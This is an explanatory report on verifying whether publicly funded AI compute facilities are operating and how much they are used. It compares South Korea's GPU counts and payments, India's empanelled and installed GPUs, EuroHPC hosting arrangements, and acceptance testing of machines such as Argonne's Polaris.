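# Verifying that publicly funded AI compute facilities are operating and how much they are used

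## Publicly funded AI compute and what there is to check

Publicly funded AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that a government pays for, wholly or in part, so that researchers, companies or public bodies can use it. "Compute" means processing power and the hardware, software and buildings that supply it. Some governments build supercomputers, some buy processors for companies to run, and some subsidise the hourly rent of privately owned machines. In every case the public body that pays, the funder, later has to establish whether the machines run and how much they are used. This is hard because a different organisation, the operator, usually runs the machines and keeps most of the records.

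### GPUs, clusters and GPU-hours

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, which, like training an AI model, requires many small calculations at the same time. One GPU is seldom enough, so servers hold several each, and a fast network joins the servers into a cluster. Users submit jobs that run on anywhere from one GPU to thousands. Isambard-AI, a British cluster, has 5,448 GPUs across 1,362 servers, with four in each, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

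Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour, so ten GPUs running for a day make 240 GPU-hours. A figure in GPU-hours can describe either what a machine offers or what its users take, so it is hard to interpret unless the source states which. Britain allocates time on its public machines in GPU-hours. According to the entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) in the OECD's policy database, a first-time user can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to keep four or five GPUs running continuously. A large research partnership can get up to 150,000 over six months, enough for about 34 GPUs.

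TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* reported that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI's small first phase, which had 168 GPUs, between January and early June 2025. Running continuously, those GPUs would have supplied a little over 600,000 GPU-hours in that time, so the projects used about a sixth of the maximum. Whether that is low depends on facts these figures don't include, such as how many of those hours the machine was open to users and whether anyone else was running jobs on it.

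Governments fund these facilities mainly because training large models has become too expensive for universities and small firms. Davies and Vipra (2025) describe a "compute divide" between a handful of technology companies and everyone else in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They found that policymakers also worried about national competitiveness, dependence on foreign suppliers, and research that companies might neglect, such as work on AI safety. Funding has grown in response, and the British government has committed £1 billion to expand its public AI capacity at least twentyfold by 2030.

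### Who pays, who runs the machines, who keeps the records

Isambard-AI is the simplest case because the state pays for it and a university runs it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funded the £225 million facility, and the University of Bristol's Bristol Centre for Supercomputing built and operates it, according to the university's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. The government has the funding agreement and the list of projects it has admitted, while the centre has the logs of what ran, when and on how many GPUs.

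South Korea buys GPUs with public money and has cloud companies install and run them. One of them, NHN Cloud, has put 7,656 Nvidia B200 GPUs into a data centre in Seoul, where they serve four teams building AI models for the government's national programme (한, 2026, *'AI 국가대표' 뒷받침하는 NHN클라우드…'팩토리X 서울' 가동*, ZDNet Korea). The government chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice for a further purchase worth 2.08 trillion won (한, 2026, *정부 GPU 확충에 네이버·삼성·엘리스 선정…내년 베라루빈 도입*). The ministry knows what it bought and to whom it promised the GPUs, but the machine records are held by several companies, each with its own systems.

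Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme approved in 2024, private cloud companies offer GPUs at agreed prices and the Indian government subsidises approved users, so the state need not own any GPUs. The programme calls the GPUs on offer "empanelled", but they are not necessarily installed. According to the columnist Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the programme has brought more than 38,000 GPUs on board, at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* that by August 2026 the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, enough to occupy 38,000 GPUs for about ten days. These two official measures of the programme differ widely, but comparing them does not give a rate of use, because nobody can run a job on a GPU that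 is only on offer. The government can count the hours it sanctioned, but it relies on the companies' meters and invoices to know how many hours users consumed.

The European Union (EU) shares the cost with its member states through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers and entrusts each one to a "hosting entity", typically a national computing centre. Under the founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU covers up to half the cost of buying and half the cost of running the largest machines, and the host's country or a group of countries pays the rest. The Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers* explains that since 2024 the scheme has included "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer and a data centre with support for people developing AI models. There are now 19, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*.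 The host keeps the logs and compiles the usage figures, but the regulation obliges it to send the EU an audit report and data on the use of access time by 31 January each year.

China's arrangement is the most scattered. Davies and Vipra note that local governments fund and run some of its public data centres. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) reports that cities also issue vouchers that cut the price of computing by 40 to 50 per cent for AI start-ups and researchers. Many local operators and the authorities that back them therefore hold the records. Anyone who wants a national figure has to add up local returns from officials who are reporting on their own projects.

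### From announcement to computation

A facility passes through several stages before it does useful work, and the number of GPUs can shrink at each one. Suppose a government announces a centre with 1,000 GPUs. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | What has happened | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister has stated the planned size | 1,000 |
| Contracted | The buyer has signed orders, and the budget stretched to fewer GPUs than planned | 900 |
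| Delivered | The hardware has reached the site, except for one late shipment | 800 |
| Accepted | The GPUs have passed the acceptance test, the agreed trials after which the buyer takes them over and pays in full | 700 |
| In service | Users can reach them; the operator is keeping the others back for repairs | 640 |
| Allocated | The funder has promised them to named projects | 600 |
| Occupied | Users' jobs hold them, in an average hour | 400 |
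| Computing | Their own counters show them calculating, in an average hour | 240 |

Every number in the right-hand column is correct, and so are the percentages calculated from them below. The funder can say that projects have taken up 94 per cent of the GPUs in service (600 of 640). The operator can report that jobs occupy 62.5 per cent of them (400 of 640). A critic can divide 240 by the 1,000 GPUs in the announcement and get 24 per cent.

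Some of the shrinkage is normal, because GPUs break and a cluster needs some free GPUs to keep users from queueing. A job can also hold a GPU while it loads data or waits for a researcher to type the next command, so occupied and computing are separate rows. The technical measures of use address that gap. The order of the rows isn't strict, because a funder can allocate GPUs before they arrive, or promise more GPU-hours than the machine can supply, expecting that some projects won't use their share.

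The early stages of Isambard-AI are publicly documented. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) reports that the government announced the award on 13 September 2023 and that the university gave the contract to the manufacturer HPE in mid-October. By 26 March 2024 the first 168 GPUs were on site and had repeated their factory tests. The team then expected the first users in May or June and the full system in production by the end of the year. When the first phase went live, Computer Weekly quoted the centre's director as saying that the other 5,280 GPUs would arrive later that summer. The university's own timeline puts pilot users in late 2024, installation of the main system in early 2025, acceptance in the middle of that year and "real users from August". For most of a year, then, the project had 5,448 GPUs under contract but only 168 on site, about 3 per cent. Even so, the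 project was fast by the university's estimate that a machine of this scale normally takes three to five years from funding to deployment.

The European count needs the same care, because a machine can be procured years before it is working. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* counts twelve procured machines. In November 2026, the organisation was still preparing for Alice Recoque, its second machine able to perform a billion billion operations a second, to arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

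South Korea is a real case from the lower half of the table. The government had allocated 10,104 GPUs to 215 projects, and 51.8 per cent of the GPUs, about 5,230, were in use as of September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which relays a Korean news agency's account from industry sources. It would be true to say both that these GPUs were fully allocated and that about half were unused. "In use" could itself mean either that a GPU was occupied or that it was computing.

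### Operating and used are separate questions

The upper rows of the table cover whether the facility operates. Each is a dated event that a document or test can confirm or rule out, such as the hardware arriving or the machine passing its trials. The last two rows cover how much people use the facility. Use changes from hour to hour, so a figure for it needs a period, a measure and a total to divide by. Allocation does not fit neatly into either group, because it records a promise. It is also the easiest of the usage-like figures for a funder to produce, since the funder made the promise.

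A cluster can pass every test and still go unused because the application process is slow or few researchers know how to use it. Occupancy can also be high when most of a cluster is broken, because it counts only the GPU-hours available. If 900 of 1,000 GPUs are out of order and users hold the remaining 100 around the clock, occupancy is 100 per cent.

Where private companies own and run the machines, a GPU can be operating and in use without serving the public programme. The winning bidders in India's programme are likely to sell capacity to firms abroad as well, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A GPU in the public count may therefore be running a foreign customer's work, and the public programme gets nothing from the hours spent on it.

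### Why the funder knows less

The funder relies mainly on documents from the operator, who sees the machine every day. Under EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft model contract for its mid-range supercomputers, the host supervises delivery and reports on it. The host then performs the acceptance test and, if the machine complies, informs EuroHPC JU, which then authorises payment to the vendor. Once the machine is running, the host also writes the regular reports on service, utilisation and performance. The funder may inspect the site, the documents and the test reports before it signs off the preparation of the building, and the regulation provides for access by auditors and fraud investigators. But an inspection takes expert staff and a reason to send them, so in an ordinary year the funder relies on the host's reports.

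The arrangement makes sense because computing centres have engineers and funding agencies mostly don't. Davies and Vipra found that most public schemes are hybrids for reasons of expertise and cost. They also warn that hybrids risk giving up public control, which includes control over the figures.

A funder that knows less than the operator may still not push hard for better numbers, because both may gain from the larger figure. The operator wants its next grant or contract, and under the model agreement a host that persistently misses its obligations may owe damages of up to €1 million a year. The funder has announced a number and has to defend the spending to a parliament. When Isambard-AI's first 168 GPUs went live, the minister responsible called it "a groundbreaking moment for UK science, innovation and technology", as Computer Weekly reported. Either side can give a larger number without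 falsifying anything, by quoting a figure from higher up the table. But a funder in dispute with a supplier wants the defects counted, and a ministry planning to move GPUs away from idle projects needs to know which projects those are. Delay still favours the larger number, because the hardware loses value within a few years whether or not anyone has established how much work it did.

Different kinds of evidence available to a funder, or to an outsider checking on one, cover different rows of the table. Contracts, payments and delivery records cover the stages up to delivery. Acceptance tests show that a machine worked on the days of the trial, and operators' annual reports describe what happened afterwards. Machine logs record occupancy and computation directly. Ministries give parliaments figures drawn from some mixture of these sources. Journalists and analysts without access to the site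 make estimates from interviews, satellite images and electricity use. Auditors can demand the underlying records and compare them with the claims.

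## Contracts, payments and deliveries

A purchase of GPUs produces three sets of records before anyone can run a job. The contract states the number and model of GPUs the supplier must deliver, the price and the deadline. Payment records show the amount, date and recipient of each payment. Delivery records list what reached the site. The funder signs the contract and makes the payments, so it relies less on the operator for these records than for those from any later stage. But a funder can order GPUs, and even pay for them, months before they arrive, so a government that counts its orders will report more GPUs than are available to its researchers.

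South Korea is the best-documented case, because in October 2026 a member of its parliament obtained figures for each stage.

### South Korea's 260,000 GPUs

The South Korean government announced in October 2025, while hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, that the country would secure 260,000 GPUs, with 50,000 for the state and 210,000 for private companies. Two months later, Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs* already described all 260,000 as "acquired by South Korea".

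Choi Hyung-doo, the lead opposition member on the parliament's science committee, asked the Ministry of Science and ICT and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs the ministry's purchases, what the number consisted of. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026) reported their answers. The figures came from the ministry and NIPA themselves, although an opposition politician has reason to present them unfavorably.

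The 210,000 private GPUs, 81 per cent of the headline number, are the sum of four announcements: 60,000 for the internet company Naver and 50,000 each for SK Telecom, Hyundai Motor and Samsung. The ministry replied that it had no agreement or firm commitment from any of them, so the government has no contract to enforce. It has no delivery dates to check either. The ministry gave no yearly figures because the companies had not settled them or regarded them as trade secrets. SK Telecom plans to start service in stages from 2029, Hyundai has yet to work out the details, and Samsung expects to bring in its GPUs over several years.

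The government aims to complete its own 50,000 by 2028. The table puts all 260,000 GPUs into the stages that 한 reported.

| Status in early October 2026 | GPUs | Share of 260,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' plans, with no agreement behind them | 210,000 | 80.8% |
| State target, not yet ordered | about 18,700 | 7.2% |
| Ordered by the state, not yet delivered | about 7,100 | 2.7% |
| Being installed | about 11,100 | 4.3% |
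| In service | 13,100 | 5.0% |

The 11,100 GPUs consist of 8,500 for a new national supercomputer and about 2,600 from the 2026 purchase. The 13,100 in service all come from the 2025 purchase, but not all of them serve the public programme. According to the OECD's policy database, the state's share of that purchase is 6,120 of the 7,656 GPUs at NHN Cloud, 2,296 of the 3,056 at Naver Cloud and 2,040 of the 2,424 at Kakao. In total, the state has 10,456 and the three companies have 2,680 for their own business.

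### Counting in B200 equivalents

The ministry told Choi that it had secured about 35,000 of the state's 50,000 GPUs. Contracts and orders came to about 32,000, though the separate items add up to only 31,300 and the reported breakdown does not explain the difference. The ministry reached about 35,000 by counting the next-generation GPUs that had not yet arrived as the number of Nvidia B200s that would give the same performance. The total is therefore not a count of GPUs, and no combination of rows in the table adds up to it.

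Converting GPU counts into B200 equivalents makes them more useful for planning how much research the machines can support. The 2026 purchase consists of 7,688 B300s, an improved version of the B200, and 2,016 GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. 김 (2026) reported in *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행* that the ministry had aimed for 15,000 B200s. The total of 9,704 GPUs is 35 per cent below that target, but the ministry put their performance at about that of 19,000 B200s, which is 27 per cent above it (the ministry said "about 30").

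The answer depends on the work the chips are doing. *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026) cites Nvidia figures that put a B300 at 1.5 times the speed of a B200 for running finished models with low-precision arithmetic, and at twice the speed for one step that matters for long texts. A single exchange rate has to use one of these ratios or blend them, and the totals are reported without the rates used to calculate them.

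It is possible to work backwards to rough rates. Let *v* be the number of B200s that one Vera Rubin GPU counts for, and *b* the number for one B300. The June total then gives

2,016*v* + 7,688*b* ≈ 19,000.

In October the conversion added about 3,000 to the count. If it applied only to the Vera Rubin GPUs, then 2,016(*v* − 1) ≈ 3,000, so each Vera Rubin counted as about 2.5 GPUs (*v*). The June equation then implies that the ministry counted each B300 as about 1.8 GPUs (*b*) in June, but as one in October. Using the June method in October would have given a total of about 40,600. The same orders can therefore be reported as 31,300, 35,000 or 40,600 GPUs "secured". A consistent conversion would also count each of the 3,056 older H200s from the 2025 purchase as less than one GPU, which none of these totals does.

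Headlines can also repeat converted figures without saying they are converted. The headline of Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) announces the arrival of 19,000 B200s and Vera Rubin in South Korea. The 2026 purchase contains no B200s, and the 19,000 figure already includes the Vera Rubin GPUs. The article's summary correctly gives the figure as a B200 equivalent.

### The 2026 purchase: money ahead of hardware

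On 24 June 2026, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice signed agreements under the ministry's programme for the 9,704 GPUs, at a total of 2.0793 trillion won. The state will use 6,376 of them. 김 reported that the companies will keep the other 3,328, all B300s, for their own cloud services and AI models. About a third of the GPUs in the official total will therefore not be open to public projects.

By the autumn, three percentages described how far this purchase had got.

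| What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget executed by the end of August | 1.6614 trillion won out of a budget of 2.0831 trillion | 79.8% |
| Money paid to the companies, on 7 July | 1.0396 trillion won out of contracts worth 2.0793 trillion | 50.0% |
| GPUs delivered by 8 October | 2,608 out of 9,704 | 26.9% |

The first two differ because the ministry counts money as executed once it releases the funds. Of the 1.6614 trillion won recorded as executed, NIPA still held 621.8 billion to pay the companies later. More than a third of the "executed" money had therefore only moved from one public body to another. This is a legitimate use of the word in government accounting, but it is not evidence that any GPUs were delivered.

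The second and third figures differ because the programme paid half the contract price in advance, two weeks after signing and before the companies had to deliver anything. Buyers often accept this because a supplier has to place its own orders first, and prices for memory and storage were rising that year. At the average contract price of about 214 million won per GPU, the 2,608 GPUs delivered by 8 October were worth roughly 560 billion won. The state had paid about 480 billion won more than that for GPUs it had not yet received. This estimate is crude because no Vera Rubin GPUs had arrived, and they probably cost more than B300s.

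The 26.9 per cent figure describes only a single day. Another 4,064 B300s were due later in October, which would have raised the rate to 69 per cent. Samsung SDS had received nothing by 8 October. The remaining 1,016 B300s, for Naver Cloud, were due in February 2027, and the Vera Rubin GPUs were due in December and February. Some Vera Rubin hardware had reached the country by 26 November, according to Edaily. *삼성SDS "내년 3월 베라 루빈 GPU 서비스 개시…아시아 최초 기대"* (김, 2026) reported from Samsung SDS's earnings call that the company expects to open its Vera Rubin service in March 2027.

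The 2025 purchase had a lag of similar length. The ministry planned to begin supplying those GPUs as early as October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*, but the first projects received theirs in February 2026, about six months after the contracts. Low deliveries in October 2026 therefore don't by themselves indicate that the second purchase was going badly, though they show that no one could have detected such a problem from the budget figure.

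As a safeguard, the ministry is holding back the second half of the price. It told Choi that it would pay this balance before the end of 2026, after checking that the GPUs had arrived and that installation was progressing. But deliveries are scheduled to run into February 2027. At least 1,016 GPUs, and up to 3,032 depending on how many Vera Rubin GPUs arrive in December, will not have arrived by the end of 2026. The ministry can pay for them anyway and give up the safeguard, or it can withhold the part of the balance that covers them and carry the money into the next year. As 한 noted, the ministry had not made clear which rule would apply. The same choice will arise on a larger scale, because the draft budget for 2027 contains 3.85 trillion won for another 10,000 GPUs.

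### India's empanelled and installed GPUs

India's public count starts at an even earlier stage than South Korea's, when bidders offer GPUs. *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, says that approved bidders "have offered 14,517 GPUs" at the lowest price bid, against a target of 10,000. Business Standard reports that ten companies won approval "to procure and supply" 18,693 GPUs in the same first round. The smaller figure may cover only GPUs offered at the lowest price.

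The best evidence of installation comes from a review meeting on 16 June 2025. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, citing the Economic Times, reported that the programme had approved 34,333 GPUs in two rounds and that companies had installed over 17,300, about half. Two of the ten first-round companies, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed none. They replied, correctly, that they had until 7 August, six months after their letters of intent. The second-round companies had had much less time, so half was not a bad result for that date.

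The number of onboarded GPUs has kept growing since then. *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament in March 2026 that the programme had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs and was providing them to start-ups and universities. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* records that in August the government reported 15 approved providers and the hours it had sanctioned. Neither announcement seems to have included the number of GPUs installed, and the latest public count appears to be the 17,300 from June 2025. The share installed by March 2026 may have been well above the 45 per cent obtained by dividing 17,300 by 38,231, because the companies had nine more months to install GPUs.

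Payment records might help, but India's have the opposite weakness to South Korea's. The website veda.ng, citing an annex to a parliamentary answer, reports that the agency running the mission had received 4.0 billion rupees by 9 February 2026, or 3.9 per cent of the mission's five-year budget. This sum covers everything the mission does, including training courses and start-up funding. The government subsidises the hours that users consume, so low spending could mean that GPUs were missing, that few people wanted them or that invoicing was slow.

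Paying by the hour protects the Indian state in one way, since a GPU that nobody installed costs it nothing. For the same reason, the state has had little financial need to find out how many GPUs there are. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, the government will instead buy five years of GPU time from the winners in advance and hand it out as applicants come forward, according to Business Standard. A missing GPU will then be a loss to the taxpayer. Five years on 10,000 GPUs is 438 million GPU-hours, about 47 times what the programme had sanctioned by August 2026. At the 115 rupees an hour that earlier rounds averaged, that time would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the mission's budget.

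### Checks open to a funder

The most direct check is an inventory. Servers and their GPUs carry serial numbers, so a funder can require the supplier to list these on the invoice and then compare the list with the hardware in the racks. This catches hardware that never arrived, a cheaper model substituted for the one ordered, and a GPU that a company has pledged to two programmes. It would also quickly settle the question about India, because a company can't supply serial numbers for GPUs it hasn't bought yet. Such a list would fit naturally in South Korea, where NHN Cloud's GPUs from the 2025 purchase count as a national asset, according to DigitalToday.

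An inventory proves that GPUs are present and who owns them, but not that they are switched on. It also goes out of date whenever the operator replaces a faulty part. In South Korea, the same operators run the state's 4,360 B300s and the companies' 3,328. Unless the inventory records which serial numbers belong to the state, an operator could count failed GPUs as the state's and keep the working ones for its customers. An inventory cannot confirm a total given in B200 equivalents, so the funder has to count the GPUs of each model first and then convert.

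Someone then has to check on site that the hardware is there. DigitalToday reported that the South Korean ministry inspected sites before it chose three of the five bidders in 2026. A visit at that stage can only show whether a company is ready to receive the hardware. An inspector who visits after delivery does not need to check every machine. The B300s come eight to a server, so the 2026 purchase should fill 961 servers. If 5 per cent of those were missing, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing server (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If 1 per cent were missing, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent.

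That calculation holds only if the inspector picks the servers and the operator cannot prepare for the choice. An operator with several sites and a week's notice could move equipment, and in a commercial data centre, machines serving paying customers look the same as those serving the state. A visit also provides evidence about only one day. Inspectors can rule out borrowed hardware by matching serial numbers during the visit, so the two checks work better together.

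Payment by milestone gives the supplier a reason to produce the evidence. The buyer divides the price into instalments and releases each one when the supplier proves that it has reached an agreed stage. South Korea's arrangement, with half paid in advance and half after checks, is a simple version. The European model contract for mid-range supercomputers is stricter about the later stages, since payment to the vendor follows the acceptance test. A finer schedule for the 2026 purchase might have released the second half in proportion to the GPUs installed at each company. Samsung SDS would then have received only its advance by 8 October.

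Suppliers work towards whatever event triggers payment. If that event is delivery, the hardware will arrive on time but may then sit unused until power or cooling is ready. If payment comes later, the supplier must borrow to buy the hardware and will add the interest to its bid, and smaller companies may not bid at all. Once the buyer has paid the last instalment, often years before the machine is retired, milestones no longer give it leverage over the supplier. India also set a milestone, a six-month deadline for installation, but because the state paid only for hours used, it had no instalment to withhold from a company that had installed nothing.

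Choi asked the government to publish separate figures for GPUs contracted, delivered and operating, and repeated the request after the parliamentary hearings, according to 박 (2026), in *최형두 의원 "GPU 확보보다 활용 중요...예산·인프라 계획 점검"*. This would take little extra work, because the ministry and NIPA already had the figures and produced them when he asked. Regular publication would let outsiders follow GPUs from contract to operation and notice when progress stops. If a minister announced that 35,000 GPUs had been secured, the published figures would also show that 13,100 were in service.

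Because his three columns start at the contract, they would leave out the plans and targets that make up most of the 260,000, and ministers could go on quoting those. For example, the planned National AI Computing Center has a target of 15,000 GPUs by 2028, but Money Today (2026) reported when work on the site began that its builders had not decided which models to use. The figures would also come from the same companies and agencies, so publishing them would make errors easier to spot but would not make the returns more reliable. The government would also need to define "operating" for the last column. In late October NIPA invited users to try 480 of the new B300s for 43 days, to test them before regular service began. Those GPUs had arrived and were about to run users' jobs, so the government could have entered them as either delivered or operating.

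## Acceptance tests and operators' annual reports

GPUs that have been delivered and connected to power can still produce wrong results, run slowly, or fail when thousands of them work on one job. Buyers check for these faults in an acceptance test, which lasts a few weeks, before they take over the machine and make the main payment. In the years that follow, a funder depends mostly on the operator's reports of how often the machine was available and how much of its computing time people used.

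### How Argonne tested Polaris

One of the best-documented tests took place in early 2022 at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The laboratory's supercomputing centre, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), had bought a machine called Polaris with money from the US Department of Energy (DOE). Polaris has 2,240 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 560 servers, or "nodes". Homerding, Lenard and colleagues report in *Polaris and Acceptance Testing* that the centre wrote a plan with conditions for starting and finishing each phase, and a checklist giving each test's expected result and owner. ALCF's staff ran the tests. The suppliers, HPE and Nvidia, could follow the results in the testing software but not change anything there.

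The functional tests came first. Staff checked the installed hardware and software against the bill of materials, the list of everything the supplier owed. They also restarted the machine, sent jobs of many sizes through the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to nodes), checked how the system handled power and network faults, and scanned it for known security holes.

For the performance tests, ALCF chose six scientific programs with many users, among them a simulation of the universe and a deep-learning program that cleans up images from a particle detector. It used results from an older Argonne machine with the same model of GPU to predict how fast each program should run. Every run that finished also had to give the correct answer. Other tests measured single components. Every node reached at least 95 per cent of its peak speed in matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates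 AI training, so there were no slow GPUs that an average would have concealed. The centre ran the functional and performance phases together and finished them in less than a week.

In the last phase, which tested stability, ALCF kept the machine busy for three weeks with a mix of jobs that used between one node and all 560. Software resubmitted each test as soon as it ended.

| Requirement | Result |
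|---|---|
| 21 days without a break | 20 days and 17 hours |
| Availability of at least 95% | 99.7% |
| Test jobs holding at least 90% of the available node-hours | 95.7% |
| At least one 24-hour period with no job failure caused by the machine | Six such periods |

ALCF stopped the test about seven hours early because the results already met the limits for the full 21 days. Even a total outage for the remaining hours would have left availability at about 98 per cent. The 95.7 per cent figure is not evidence of demand, because ALCF supplied all the jobs itself.

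Restarting the whole Polaris system took longer than the acceptance test allowed. Homerding and Lenard (2023), in slides also titled *Polaris and Acceptance Testing*, add that ALCF left out 14 of the 131 tests on its checklist. It postponed some until a network upgrade or the arrival of missing equipment. Two others covered events that had already happened but that nobody had recorded. Because of a cable shortage, only 36 of the 50 nodes that connect the machine to its storage were in use, so the centre lowered its storage speed targets in proportion. These decisions were sensible, but they show that a buyer can judge a system acceptable without it passing every test. A funder should therefore ask for the list of exceptions along with the certificate.

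The exceptions were more serious for AI work than they appear from the summary figures. The deep-learning program for detector images missed its speed targets and failed to start on 512 nodes. In the stability phase it ran on at most 128 nodes, and the only other deep-learning program ran on one node. The three weeks of testing therefore gave good evidence that Polaris could run very large simulations, but much less evidence that it could train a model on most of its GPUs.

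The machine ran 99,381 jobs with 146 failures, a rate of about 0.15 per cent. But the published breakdown by program covers only 90,411 of the jobs and 87 of the failures, and more than two thirds of those jobs were single-node hardware benchmarks, only three of which failed. One physics program failed in 21 of 2,947 runs, or 0.7 per cent. The breakdown lists 32 failures as caused by hardware, an average of one every 15 or 16 hours. A training run across the whole machine would have been exposed to every hardware fault, so it would have needed to save its progress often, even though availability was 99.7 per cent.

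Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee follows much the same sequence on its own DOE machines. For Summit, a supercomputer that opened in 2018, ORNL reports more than 600 tests and close to 30,000 jobs in a 336-hour (two-week) stability phase. According to ORNL, no high-severity failure may occur during this phase. The contract for Summit's successor, Frontier, set minimum speeds for some programs, according to staff of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF, 2022).

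Some faults appear only when most of a machine is under heavy load. *Automated service monitoring in the deployment of ARCHER2* (2023) describes a test run on 5,500 nodes of a British national supercomputer during which the power draw repeatedly rose and fell. In further tests, leaving out the suspect nodes reduced or removed the problem. Checking one server at a time could easily have missed it.

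An acceptance test also goes out of date. *ClusterBench* (2026) notes that acceptance happens once, whereas operators can run health checks daily or weekly and compare each component's speed with its speed when new. ALCF's automated tests proved useful after HPE replaced all 560 of the stand-in processors that Polaris had used alongside its GPUs during acceptance. When ALCF reran the tests, it found failing nodes, some with parts that had probably been knocked during the replacement. It then ran a second stability test, which lasted three days. A funder could ask for a similar repeat every year, which would take a few days of machine time.

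### South Korea's trial service

South Korea is using a lighter method for the new B300 GPUs in its 2026 purchase. From 30 October to 11 December 2026, the purchasing agency NIPA is lending 480 of them, in 60 servers, to small companies, universities and research institutes. Each project gets one to four servers (8 to 32 GPUs) for free, so 15 to 60 projects can take part. A NIPA official told 최 that the GPUs needed testing and that the agency would use the feedback to prepare a regular service in 2027.

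An acceptance test like Argonne's can miss problems that real users will notice, because users bring software and habits that the operator's tests don't cover. The sign-up process may be confusing, a common program may be missing, or data may take days to upload. Any of these problems could leave a working cluster underused.

The trial is weaker evidence that the hardware works. No project gets more than 32 GPUs, so the trial can't show whether hundreds of servers work together on one job. The load also depends on what the users happen to run. If half of them spend the first two weeks preparing their data, the GPUs will be lightly used during that time. The trial covers only 480 of the 4,360 B300s that the state will use, or 11 per cent. 최 reports no pass mark for the trial, and the ministry's stated conditions for paying the rest of the purchase price concern delivery and installation. The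 43-day trial could complement an acceptance test but would not replace one.

Dawn is a British machine at the University of Cambridge that uses Intel processors instead of Nvidia GPUs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to parliament, Narayan (2026) explains that in July 2024 a limited service on about 400 chips supported both early users and the commissioning of the system. By July 2025, about 1,024 chips were in operation. Describing Dawn as "in use" in July 2024 would therefore have been accurate for less than half of the machine.

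### What a TOP500 place proves

Governments more often quote a machine's rank in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that Isambard-AI ranked 11th and Dawn 92nd in November 2025. A year later they ranked 15th and 117th.

The list ranks machines by their speed on one program, High-Performance Linpack, which solves a very large set of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. The solution takes about 2*n*³/3 arithmetic steps on any machine, so dividing that number by the run time gives the machine's speed. If *n* is 20 million, the work comes to about 5.3 × 10²¹ steps, and a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about an hour and a half. The equations alone fill 3.2 petabytes of memory, more than 30,000 GPUs with 100 gigabytes each can hold. A machine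 can't reach that speed unless most of its GPUs, its network and its power supply work together for the whole run.

A high ranking is therefore good evidence that the hardware exists and once ran at close to full scale. It would reveal whether a government had bought 1,000 GPUs but announced 5,000. But a run of an hour and a half doesn't show how the machine was used for the other 8,700 or so hours of the year. The run also doesn't require outside users, and operators often do it before they have any.

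| Machine | Place on the list | Open to users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 12th, November 2021 | August 2022 | 9 months |
| Frontier | 1st, May 2022 | April 2023 | 11 months |
| Aurora | 2nd, June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months |

Polaris was on the list almost four months before the stability test began. Frontier was the world's fastest computer in May 2022, according to OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility*, but OLCF's user survey gives April 2023 as the date it opened to users. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) reports that Aurora, Argonne's newest large machine, ranked second on the June 2024 list. ALCF completed Aurora's acceptance testing that December, and ALCF's *Aurora’s First Year* gives January 2025 as the start of service.

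A change in rank is equally poor evidence of how a machine is performing. Isambard-AI and Dawn had the same number of chips in April 2026 as when the service began, according to Narayan. They lost places because faster machines joined the list. The list also carries an old score forward until the operator submits a new one, so a machine could be idle for a year and keep its listed speed.

Scores can also rise without new hardware. In 2024, engineers at Oak Ridge and the chipmaker AMD raised Frontier's score by more than 12 per cent, to 1.353 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, by improving its Linpack software. Linpack requires more precise arithmetic than most AI work. Frontier was more than eight times as fast on a version of the test that allows lower precision, so two machines ranked similarly on the main list can differ widely in their value for AI.

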